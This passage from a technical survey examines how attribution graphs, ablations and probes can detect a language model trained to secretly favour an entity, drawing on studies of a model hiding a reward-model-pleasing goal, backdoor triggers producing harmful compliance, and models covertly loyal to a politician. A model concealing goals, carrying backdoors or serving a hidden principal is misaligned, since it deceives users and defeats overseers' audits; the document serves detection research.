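Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the equation is exact. The first term is the part of the change that comes from the feature being more active for Halden, and the second is the part that comes from each unit of activity having a larger effect.

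Suppose the feature has an activation of 4 for Halden and 1 for the control, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Its contribution is 1.2 for Halden and 0.1 for the control, a difference of 1.1. The activation part is the difference in activation times the average weight, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The weight part is the average activation times the difference in weight, 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The weight $w$ can differ between the two prompts even though the transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors stay the same. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes how transcoders separate an input-dependent component from one that depends only on the transcoder's weights. In an attribution graph this separation is incomplete, because $w$ also includes the matrix $J$, which contains the prompt's attention patterns and normalisation denominators. A change in $w$ therefore means that attention or normalisation differed between the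 two prompts. For example, the answer position might attend more to the position of Halden's name.

Dividing the change this way is partly a convention. Of the 1.1, 0.3 comes from the extra activation at the control's weight, 0.2 from the extra weight at the control's activation, and 0.6 from the two increases together. The formula splits that 0.6 equally between the two parts, so the exact size of either part doesn't mean much when both factors change a lot.

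This table shows the full sum for Halden and Control E, whose margin of 1.0 equals the average of the controls. All the numbers are invented.

| Node | Halden | Control E | Change | From activation | From weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-related feature | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "Well-known supplier" feature | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Meets requirements" feature | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
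| Error nodes | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | not split | not split |
| Prompt tokens and constants | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | not split | not split |
| Margin | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The "meets requirements" feature contributes a quarter of Halden's margin, so it would look important in a graph of the Halden prompt alone, but it plays no part in why the model favours Halden over the other name.

The error nodes account for 0.1 of the 1.4 gap. It is better to report their share separately. Assigning an error node an activation of 1 would count its whole change as a change in weight, which would be misleading because the unexplained remainder may be something quite different on each prompt. If the error nodes had accounted for 1.0 of the gap, the comparison couldn't have explained why the model favours one entity.

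With several controls, the researcher can do this for each pair and average the results, which still add up to the asymmetry.

In a real graph, many of the features that feed directly into the margin will be general ones like "say yes", which are more active for Halden because of something earlier in the graph. A feature's input is also a sum of activations times weights, so the same formula applies to these features. The researcher can use it to trace the differences back, feature by feature, to the name.

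### Deciding which changes matter

Thresholds can make small differences look large. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the most active features at each position. Switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the total change. A standard graph leaves out the features that switch on.

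Li studied small models, and in a pair of autoencoders whose feature activations rise from zero without a jump, features that switched on or off made up only 5% of the change. But the transcoders described earlier use JumpReLU, where activations jump from zero once the input passes a threshold. A feature that is active for Halden and inactive for every control might therefore be only slightly above its threshold for Halden and slightly below it for the others. Comparing the feature's input with its threshold on each prompt would show whether this is the case.

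Features that switch on or off don't necessarily determine the answer. Li corrected the graph by recalculating which features would be active, and on one pair this cut the median error in predicting feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's choice between verb forms would change.

Another difficulty is that almost everything in the graph changes a little. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) compare two graphs with the same transcoder and prompt, but change the model instead of the name. In their main example, they edit the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Across 500 such edits, nodes counted as new made up an average of 94% of the edited model's graph.

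To filter these, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, whose answers the edit should not have affected. They kept only the nodes with a larger change than 99% of those measured, which left 14% of the graph. For name swaps, the controls can provide a similar baseline. A researcher can compare Control A with Control B, B with C and so on, then ignore any node that changes no more for Halden than it typically does between two controls.

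Friedman and Song also found features that had no clear meaning and appeared in as many as 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated. They suggest discounting these features, which probably reflect the editing procedure. Features that change whenever any company name replaces another are worth discounting too.

Even the meaningful features covered much more than the edited fact. Moving the tower to Rome brought in features for Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. Comparing Halden with a control will likewise reveal much of the model's information about Halden, most of which may be irrelevant to the bid. The signed contributions to the margin therefore matter more than a list of everything that differs.

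Name swaps have one advantage over model edits, which is that they leave the model unchanged. Editing the model made the transcoder fit worse on the edited prompts, where the share of influence that flowed through features instead of error nodes fell by about 0.3.

### The nearest precedent: swapping Dallas for Oakland

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a newer version of the probe-prompting study mentioned in the previous section, compares graphs across names, but its prompts test factual recall, not whether the model favours an entity. One prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B should complete with "Austin". Others replace Dallas with a city in another state, or ask who wrote a book, founded a company or painted a picture.

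They label a feature by its behaviour across several prompts. A language model writes four or five probe prompts for each original prompt, with similar structure but different content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where in each probe the feature is most active, then apply fixed rules:

- A feature that peaks on the same meaningful word in at least 80% of probes, and on no other word, counts as a detector for that word.
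- A feature in a later layer that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before some meaningful word counts as promoting that word, for example "say Austin".
- A feature that is active across most of the text counts as representing a relationship.
- Most of the remaining features, which peak on a range of meaningful words, count as representing a concept.

The extra prompts, or probes, help identify what a feature does. For example, one feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so it is named "say capital". The rules then group features with the same role and name into supernodes. For Dallas, they put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

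Birardi and Paulo then compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, California. In the two graphs, 119 features had matching labels, and these carried about half of the total influence in each. Another 55 features appeared only for Dallas and 62 only for Oakland, with about a fifth of the influence. The pair is unusually similar, at around the 93rd percentile for US states. Names also tend to share more features in early layers than in late ones. For products, the average overlap between two feature sets was 50% in early layers and 16% in late layers.

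Another 29 features appeared in both graphs under different labels. Fifteen of them were labelled "say Austin" in one graph and "say Sacramento" in the other. These features seem to promote whichever capital is the answer, and their labels name a city only because of the prompts used to label them. So a "recommend Halden" label on a feature found with prompts about Halden is not evidence that the feature is specific to Halden. The same feature might be labelled "recommend Control A" on prompts about Control A.

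To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one name and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model gave the second name's answer. They repeated the procedure with the same number of random features from the same layers but outside the labelled groups, and again with the most influential features regardless of label.

| Prompts about | New answer: labelled features | New answer: random features | New answer: most influential features | Old answer gone: labelled features | Old answer gone: random features |
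|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

The first column shows a best case, because it takes the best result for each pair of names from seven combinations of labelled features, with a strength tuned to that pair. With one fixed setting, the success rates were only 31.4% for states, 6.7% for books, 23.5% for products and 4.4% for paintings. The random sets also had tuned strengths and three attempts per pair, but no choice of combinations. For states and books, the gap between the labelled and random sets is still far too large for tuning to explain, so the labels clearly capture something real. The evidence for paintings is weak.

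The last two columns, which use the fixed setting, give reason for caution when studying favouritism. For states, random features removed the old answer nearly as often as labelled ones did, and in the other three cases they removed it more often. Birardi and Paulo conclude that almost any large enough disruption can remove an answer, but producing a specific new answer requires features that carry the right information. Friedman and Song found a similar imbalance. The features they selected raised the new answer more than an equal number of the most influential features did, but were no better at suppressing the old one.

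If suppressing some "Halden" features makes a "yes" disappear, that is weak evidence by itself. The researcher needs to know whether suppressing a matched random set of features would also remove it.

### Five tests for a dedicated pathway

There is no accepted standard for calling a pathway dedicated. The following criteria are a proposal based on the definition given earlier.

| Test | Dedicated pathway | Diffuse association |
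|---|---|---|
| Specificity against controls | The set adds much more to the margin for Halden than for any control | The set also helps other well-known or well-regarded firms |
| Recurrence across unrelated tasks | The same Halden-specific features carry the favour each time | The features vary with the task, or the ones that recur are general |
| Suppression | Halden's margin falls to about the controls' level, and facts about Halden survive | Little changes, or the controls' margins fall too |
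| Transplant into a control's prompt | The control gains the favour, and only features from Halden have this effect | Features from other well-regarded firms work about as well |
| Aliases and descriptions | The favour follows any expression that the model takes to mean Halden | The favour follows descriptions of fame or quality, whichever firm they describe |

To test for specificity, the researcher should measure the set of features as a whole, because broad features can together respond to one name, as "Jordan" and "famous Michaels" do for Michael Jordan. The researcher would add up the set's contribution to the margin for Halden and for each of at least nineteen controls. Some controls should closely resemble Halden, because a pathway for payroll firms from Halden's home country could look specific to Halden if the other companies were chosen at random. A model can favour one entity very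 narrowly, at least in its behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger included counterexamples in training, their models acted on the loyalty for other politicians in at most 1 of 100 conversations.

It also helps to run the same small graph on a different name. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this with graphs made of pieces of a model's weights instead of features. Six pieces were enough to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown", and the same six also worked when "lady" replaced "princess", so the graph represented something more general than "princess". If Halden's graph still produces the favour with a control's name in the prompt, it isn't specific to Halden.

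Features that recur across tasks are informative only if they are also specific to Halden, because a general feature for reliability could plausibly help Halden with payroll bids, news summaries and hiring advice. The tasks should have little in common, and a good reputation should be irrelevant to some of them. They should also use different answer words, since otherwise the recurring features may just be ones that promote "yes". A favour that appears in only one task could still have a narrow mechanism, but that mechanism wouldn't be a dedicated pathway under this definition.

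In the suppression test, Halden's margin should fall from 2.4 to around 1.0. A much lower margin would suggest that the intervention had damaged the model's ability to judge any bid. The researcher should apply the same suppression to the controls' prompts, repeat everything with matched random sets, and ask the model factual questions about Halden before and after. If the model loses the facts along with the favour, this would not establish a dedicated pathway, because there are at least two other explanations. The intervention may have removed the model's recognition of the name, or the favour may depend on the facts, for example because the model has learned that Halden wins awards.

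The transplant test sets the chosen features on a control's prompt to the activations they had for Halden. This test is harder to pass by accident than suppression. But if the transplant makes the model treat the control as Halden, the model will favour the control regardless of what causes the favouritism. So the model should still answer factual questions about the control correctly while the transplant is in place.

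In Birardi and Paulo's experiments on states, swapping the features for the city in the prompt produced the new answer in only 8.3% of cases. Swapping those for the state and its capital did so in 43.6%, and adding the city features reduced this to 31.5%. This suggests starting with features between the name and the answer, rather than those that only detect the name. Birardi and Paulo's successful swaps mostly amplified features about 2 or 7 times, but for favour, the activations recorded on the Halden prompt are a fairer test, because strong enough amplification of almost any feature that promotes "yes" will produce a "yes".

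For the last test, the researcher replaces "Halden" with a former name, an abbreviation or a description such as "the payroll company founded by" a particular person, after checking that the model can identify Halden from the description. If only the exact spelling triggers the favour, the pathway may respond to a string of characters rather than to the company. The researcher can also describe a control as "the award-winning market leader". If the model then favours the control to the same degree, it is probably responding to reputation. Describing a role, as in "the company that built you", helps to separate favour toward a name from favour toward the model's maker.

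## Behaviours trained in on purpose: a model that pleases reward models, and backdoors

Researchers can try out tests like these on a model organism, a model that someone has deliberately given an unwanted behaviour so that others can check whether a detection method finds it. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs on one such model. The graphs help to explain why it shows the same tendency across unrelated tasks. A researcher studying favouritism would want the same kind of explanation, although this model's tendency doesn't concern a company or a person.

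The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. Its hidden goal is to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Fictional documents in its training data described an Oxford study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Training directly rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases. It also came to act on others, which suggests a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than a set of separate habits. It did not reveal this goal when users asked about its motives.

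### Features tied to the Assistant character

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost exclusively on text about the fictional study or the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each formatted as a chat between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the chat format, it was active only on a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

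Five more features that seemed related to the biases behaved similarly, activating on between 19% and 100% of the chat prompts and on at most 3% of the plain ones. The transcoder was trained on text that contained no chats, so it can't have learned the link from them.

In the graphs, the bias features get most of their input from features for the chat layout and for AI. Lindsey and colleagues think training tied the biases to the Assistant, the character the model plays in chats, because this was the simplest mechanism available. The features are then active whether or not the conversation involves reward models.

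### Poems, law schools and soup

The researchers built graphs for three prompts where the model does something odd.

| Prompt | Odd behaviour | Directly rewarded in training? | Normally | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about writing the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| What are some top law schools? | Tells the user to call 911 if they see a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
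| The same | Tells the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| The best ingredient for a soup, in one word | Answers "Chocolate" | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

For the poem, they traced the word "And", which opens the extra verse. The bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding something to a text that already seems finished, and some of these promote the words "And now". The law school graph has the same structure, with the bias features and features for law together activating features for phrases like "by the way", for reporting emergencies and for civic engagement.

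In the soup graph, by contrast, the bias features promote "Chocolate" only weakly. Features that are active on recipes without any chocolate, such as those for herbs, promote it directly and much more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training created a "hardwired" link from recipes to chocolate in addition to strengthening the general route through the bias features. Direct reward may not always create such a link, since the voting result shows no sign of one. Training rewarded that behaviour too, but suppressing the bias features eliminated it.

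The suppression results would be stronger if Lindsey and colleagues had compared them with the effect of suppressing random features, since Birardi and Paulo's experiments showed how often random features can remove an answer. The change to "vegetables" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers pushed the bias features to negative values instead of just switching them off. Bias features also appeared in all three graphs, each time with chat features as their input, which is more convincing.

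### What carries over to a named entity

Lindsey and colleagues knew the disposition in advance and could look for its features by topic. They also trained the transcoder on text that included the fictional documents, which made it more likely to learn a feature for them. An auditor without those documents might not have found such a feature. Features for well-known companies are probably easier to find, but an auditor who doesn't know which entity the model favours would have thousands of candidates to check.

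An auditor could narrow them down by adapting the chat experiment. They could run a hundred unrelated questions with and without the chat layout, and list any features for named entities that are active in nearly all the chats. If a feature for Halden, the invented payroll company, were active when a user asked about soup, that would be worth investigating. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a similar method for finding a model's most ingrained characteristics. Features for the model's maker would need separate treatment, since a feature for Anthropic could be active in every chat with Claude simply because Anthropic made the Assistant.

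Features that are always active also create a problem for the graph comparison described in the previous section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "recommend this bidder" feature switches on when its input exceeds 4. A loyalty feature active in every chat adds 3, Halden's name adds 2 and a control's name adds nothing.

| Input to "recommend this bidder" | Halden | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty feature | 3 | 3 |
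| Company name | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 (on) | 3 (off) |

Subtracting one column from the other cancels out the loyalty feature and attributes the whole difference to the name. But without the loyalty feature, Halden's total would be only 2 and the recommendation feature would stay off. So a researcher should also suppress features that are equally active on both prompts, then repeat the name-swap test to see whether the asymmetry shrinks.

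The soup graph is a reason to be cautious about negative results. Someone could train a model to favour Halden and end up with a direct link from payroll questions to "Halden" that does nothing in other tasks. This preference would be deliberate but would fail the test of recurring across tasks. Failing to find a dedicated pathway is therefore weak evidence that nobody trained the model to favour Halden. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety audits in general, because their method could easily miss the computation that matters.

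The reward-model case also leaves open whether the features can distinguish one entity from others of its type, which none of the three graphs tests. The goal in that case concerns reward models in general, whereas a model loyal to Halden would have to distinguish it from other payroll firms.

### Finding the attention heads behind a trigger

A backdoor is a response that a model has been trained to give only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a fixed phrase. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post about a benchmark of such models, lists favouring a particular entity as one possible response. However, most research on how backdoors work uses responses that are easier to measure.

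Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied three: misclassifying a news story, giving a fixed refusal and complying with a harmful request. They looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which draws on earlier positions in its own way and adds its own output to the residual stream. The two models they tested, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, have roughly a thousand heads each. The procedure has four steps:

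1. Run prompts that contain the trigger and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run a prompt without the trigger, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much more likely the trained-in response becomes.
3. Repeat this for every head over many prompts and rank the heads by their average effect.
4. Run triggered prompts again with the outputs of the top heads set to zero, and count how often the response still appears.

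The effect of head $h$ on one prompt $x$ is

$$P(y'\mid x,\;h\leftarrow\bar{h})^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

where $y'$ is the trained-in response, $|y'|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar{h}$ is the head's average output on triggered prompts. The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses don't score lower just for being long. For the fixed refusal, a single head in Llama-2's 30th layer raised this average by about 20%.

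Removing heads gave mixed results. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the response.

| Model | Response | No heads removed | 1 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news label | 100% | 98.4% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 60.9% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
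| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 75.0% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The main result in its abstract is that removing about 3% of heads cuts the trigger's success by over 90%. Removing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, achieves this in two of the six rows. On Qwen2.5, the fixed refusal became more common again as the number of heads removed rose from 16 to 32.

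Yu and Zhou's team got better results in a second experiment, where they summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into one vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer. With the best layer for each case, this cut the response to below 5% in all three Llama-2 cases. On Qwen2.5 it eliminated the wrong news labels, but the refusal still appeared 25% of the time and harmful compliance 56%. Subtracting vectors made from random heads left the response at 71% or more in every case. Perhaps subtracting the vector works better than removing the heads because other heads and the MLPs supply some of the same signal.

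### When a response disappears in name only

These percentages for the fixed refusal count only the exact sentence from training. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post, reproduced the refusal experiments and used another model to judge whether each answer was any good. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 gave the exact refusal on only 65% of new triggered prompts, but it still refused on about 99%, often with variations such as "We are sorry".

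Subtracting the vector worked better than removing heads under the stricter measure, though its effectiveness fell from 95% to 46% on Llama-2 and from 75% to 28% on Qwen2.5. The best layer also changed. On Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20, which had looked best when the measure checked only for the exact sentence. Removing heads also made answers to ordinary prompts worse, starting with the second head on Qwen2.5.

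A test of favouritism could go wrong in the same way. Even if suppressing some features makes the model less likely to answer "yes" about Halden, it may still write "certainly" or recommend Halden in a longer answer, so the researcher should measure favouritism in several formats after an intervention.

### How concentrated implanted behaviour is

The strongest evidence for concentration comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). It, rather than scoring parts one by one,uses an optimiser to search for a small set of neurons whose removal would stop the response and leave the model's other behaviour alone. Removing 0.42% of neurons, counting units in the attention layers, was enough for a fixed refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger's success on a new set of prompts fell from 100% to 0.4%, while scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than two points. Answers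 to triggered prompts also became about as similar to normal answers as those of the model without a backdoor, which partly answers the objection about reworded refusals.

Across two models and three kinds of backdoor, removing at most 0.42% of neurons cut the backdoors' success rate on new prompts to below 7% in five cases and to 30% in the sixth. But a small set of neurons that can block a behaviour isn't necessarily the whole mechanism. Removing 0.42% of neurons in Llama-3.1 and 0.18% in Qwen3-8B was enough to stop the refusal, whereas a set that could produce it by itself contained 1.7% and 6.8% of neurons respectively.

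The search also rewards small sets, so we should expect it to find them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that enforcing sparsity can hide parts of a mechanism that are spread out.

Other studies disagree about which parts of the model matter most. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disrupting single heads in key layers lowered a trigger's success by 38% to 60%, far more than disrupting most single heads did in *Backdoor Attribution*. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified the MLPs as most important. A study that examines only heads can't determine which parts matter most, and neither can an attribution graph, because it freezes attention patterns.

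Whether a mechanism looks concentrated also depends on what a researcher counts. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers gave it a harmless backdoor that makes it continue an English text in French after three Latin words. No attention head that reads the trigger accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The mechanism is spread out by that measure, but the whole signal then passes through one token position, the last token of the trigger. Disrupting that position at any layer stops the switch to French, though it also damages the model's other abilities.

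Probes that distinguish French from English don't detect the signal in many of the later layers. They classify the text as English until close to the end, when the last MLP turns the signal into French. A probe for approval might help to trace a warm summary of Halden, but it could miss favouritism that passes through the model in a similar way.

Implanted behaviour can also share parts with ordinary behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads that respond to the trigger and the heads that normally represent the output language. Depending on model size and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, compared with almost none expected by chance. An implanted preference for Halden could likewise act through the same "recommend" features that the model uses for every company, with only the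 connection into those features being specific to Halden.

Finding a feature that recognises the trigger doesn't locate that connection. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and found features in the attention and MLP outputs that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing these features rarely stopped the switch in language, and strengthening them rarely caused it. Changing features in the residual stream had a much larger effect. In one layer of the 8B model, removing a selected set of features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and strengthening a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. With the German trigger, the equivalent removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but strengthening features from the same layer had no effect. So a feature that responds only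 to Halden may just recognise the name, and a researcher has to test separately whether it affects the verdict.

### Why a fixed trigger is easier to localise than a loyalty

With a fixed trigger, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without it, knows which tokens start the signal, and usually gets an obvious response. Antoun and colleagues tried to approximate the harder case where an auditor doesn't know the trigger, by training autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some of the resulting features could still switch the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But the researchers chose those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a real auditor couldn't do. They conclude that finding the route from trigger to response still requires such comparisons.

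A broad tendency has no single phrase to remove. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied a model's susceptibility to hints from an authority. In seven tests, the researchers copied internal activity from a run without the hint into a run with it, then measured how much of the correct answer's margin over the hinted one this restored. None of the tests found a compact site responsible for the susceptibility. The tendency may be spread out and dependent on context, or the tests may have missed the site. Because nobody had implanted the tendency, its contrast with backdoors could reflect its origin as much as its breadth.

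Favouritism toward a named entity falls somewhere between these two cases. On prompts that mention Halden, the name works somewhat like a trigger, since the researcher can swap it for another. A loyalty could also affect prompts that mention only a competitor or a proposed law, where the model would have to work out what helps Halden in each case. That probably involves many features that also serve ordinary purposes. Antoun and colleagues likewise expect that backdoors with more diffuse objectives may take different routes through the model.

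The reward-model case shows that a broad disposition can depend partly on a small group of features. Suppressing that group changed what the model wrote about poems, law schools and soup, even though the other features on each route were specific to the subject. But Lindsey and colleagues found the group by searching for its topic. An auditor who started from the soup prompt alone would have seen mainly the strong links from recipe features to "Chocolate", and could easily have mistaken the answer for an isolated quirk.

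## Models trained to favour one principal

Researchers need models with known loyalties to test whether an attribution graph can reveal a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained several such models in three sizes, all versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family. They encourage others to study the models with white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity.

### Loyalty to a person or to a category

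The model is loyal to one politician, whom Lamerton and Roger keep anonymous. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encourages the user, even toward serious harm. In all other conversations, it is supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant. The table shows how often a second language model, used as a judge, detected the loyal behaviour in new conversations.

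| Conversation | Three main models | Variant trained without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme action to help the chosen politician | 69.5–70% | 77% |
| Extreme action to help another politician | 0–1% | 19% |
| Chosen politician, but no extreme action to help them | 1.5–2.5% | 22% |

The main models are therefore 99% to 100% selective for the chosen politician, and the variant is 81% selective. The variant's errors mostly involved similar politicians. It showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one substitute, but in only 10 of 83 about the other seven combined. Some substitutes appeared in only four or six conversations, so their exact ranking by error rate means little. Lamerton and Roger checked ten of the judge's positive verdicts on substitutes by hand and found three wrong, so they think the variant's true error rate is nearer 13 in 100 than 19.

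The main models seem loyal to a person, and the variant to a category of politicians. They are a good test for attribution graphs because this difference is already known from their behaviour. If a graph doesn't distinguish these models, it probably won't distinguish a dedicated pathway for Halden, the invented payroll company, from a general preference for payroll firms like it.

In the variant, we should expect features shared by similar politicians, such as those for a party or political style, to account for much of the effect. The main models are harder to predict because at least two mechanisms would produce the same selectivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for encouraging the user activates when its input exceeds 2.

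| Input to the "encourage" feature | Chosen politician | Similar politician | Distant politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal mechanism:** features for the chosen politician | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Category mechanism:** features for the political camp | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Category mechanism:** features for other members of the camp | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| **Category mechanism:** total | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A name-swap test gives the same result for both mechanisms, but in the category mechanism the model is still loyal to a camp, and training has only added exceptions. A graph of the chosen politician's prompt would show the camp features but not the exceptions, because the features that produce the exceptions are inactive on that prompt. To find them, the researcher would also have to trace the input to the "encourage" feature on the similar politician's prompt, where the large negative edge would appear.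 Suppressing the source of that edge should then make the model encourage action for the similar politician too, whereas the personal mechanism would have no comparable source to suppress.

The category mechanism may also fail for a similar politician who never appeared in the counterexamples, which a researcher could check without a graph.

The researcher needs prompts on which the loyalty changes the model's answer. An automated auditor that knew the politician and the circumstances elicited the behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of 20 conversations, but it also got loyal-looking answers from the untrained version in 70%. A graph of one such answer could easily explain ordinary compliance with an extreme request rather than the trained loyalty.

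### Liking a principal or acting for its sake

The variant also showed the behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations where the user wanted extreme action *against* the chosen politician. Lamerton and Roger suggest that it learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whether or not the action would help that politician. Knowing which name activates a pathway is therefore not enough to call the pathway a loyalty, because the model's choices should also depend on what is good for the principal.

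LoyalLens, a weekend project from July 2026, tries to measure this. Its developer, 2vane, gives a model decisions that affect a fictional principal and fits the equation

$$y=\alpha+\beta m+\gamma c$$

Here $y$ is how far the model leans toward the option that favours the principal, and $m$ is how much the principal has at stake. The term $\gamma c$ accounts for a second property of the decision, so that $\beta$ measures the effect of the stakes separately. A positive $\alpha$ means the model favours the principal even when nothing is at stake, which 2vane interprets as liking the principal. A positive $\beta$ means the model favours the principal more when the principal has more at stake, so the principal's interests seem to be a reason for the choice.

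This invented example leaves out $c$:

| Stakes for Halden ($m$) | Model that likes Halden ($\alpha=1.4$, $\beta=0$) | Model that acts for Halden's sake ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.7$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

A name-swap test at stakes of 2 would show the same favour in both models, so a tester would have to vary the stakes to tell them apart.

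2vane summarises the result for the trained models as "valence-not-reason", meaning that they favoured the principal but didn't base their decisions on its interests. This was true of models from two families. I doubt it holds for every kind of loyalty, though, because these models have under two billion parameters and may not be able to work out what would benefit a fictional company. The result does show that training can make a model favour a principal without making it act in the principal's interests.

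Even a liking for the principal may be a cause for concern. A forum post, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, lists "differential sentiment" as one form of loyalty. A model with this form might flatter its principal, overrate it or trust its statements too much.

The two kinds of favour should look different in a graph. If the model only likes Halden, a path could run from features for Halden to features for approval, with no input from the consequences of the decision. If the model acts for Halden's sake, some feature should combine Halden with the consequences, for example by switching on only when Halden is present and the decision would bring it money. Suppressing either input should then remove the favour. The researcher would need graphs for prompts with different stakes, since a single high-stakes prompt would show both inputs but not that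 the feature needs both.

### What a control model adds

The LoyalLens probe had an AUROC of 1.00, meaning it scored activity from the loyal model above activity from the control model in every pairing. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

A perfect score doesn't by itself show that the probe detects loyalty, because any two fine-tuned models may be easy to tell apart. 2vane argues that the two models' training data differ so little that only the loyalty can explain the separation. But the probe might be detecting a side effect of that small difference instead. Testing it on a third model, trained with an equally small change unrelated to any principal, would help settle this. If the probe scored that model like the loyal one, it would be a poor test of loyalty.

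The direction the probe found for one principal didn't work for another. Perhaps each loyalty has its own representation, as we would expect from dedicated pathways, but the probe could equally be picking up accidental traces of each training run. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train the same loyalty twice and see whether the direction transfers between the two runs. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, from a hackathon on the subject, provides ten small models with principals of five kinds, built to test whether a probe can work across kinds.

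The need for a control model limits who can use this method. 2vane had one because the same person trained both models. An outside auditor of a commercial model has no copy that is identical except for the suspected loyalty, and an earlier release would differ in many other ways. The developer could in principle retrain the model without the suspicious data, but would first have to identify it.

A name-swap comparison needs only one model, because its controls are other entities. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) also needs only one. It compares each feature's contribution to a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers with its contribution to the same model's aligned answers. To study favouritism, a researcher could likewise compare a model's answers that recommend Halden with its answers that don't.

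Control models do have one advantage over control entities. However carefully a tester chooses Halden's competitors, the model will know different things about them, and some of those facts may affect its answer. A loyal model and its control model should know nearly the same facts about Halden. With access to both, a tester can subtract one asymmetry from the other, a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

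$$\left[m_{\text{loyal}}(H)-m_{\text{loyal}}(C)\right]-\left[m_{\text{control}}(H)-m_{\text{control}}(C)\right]$$

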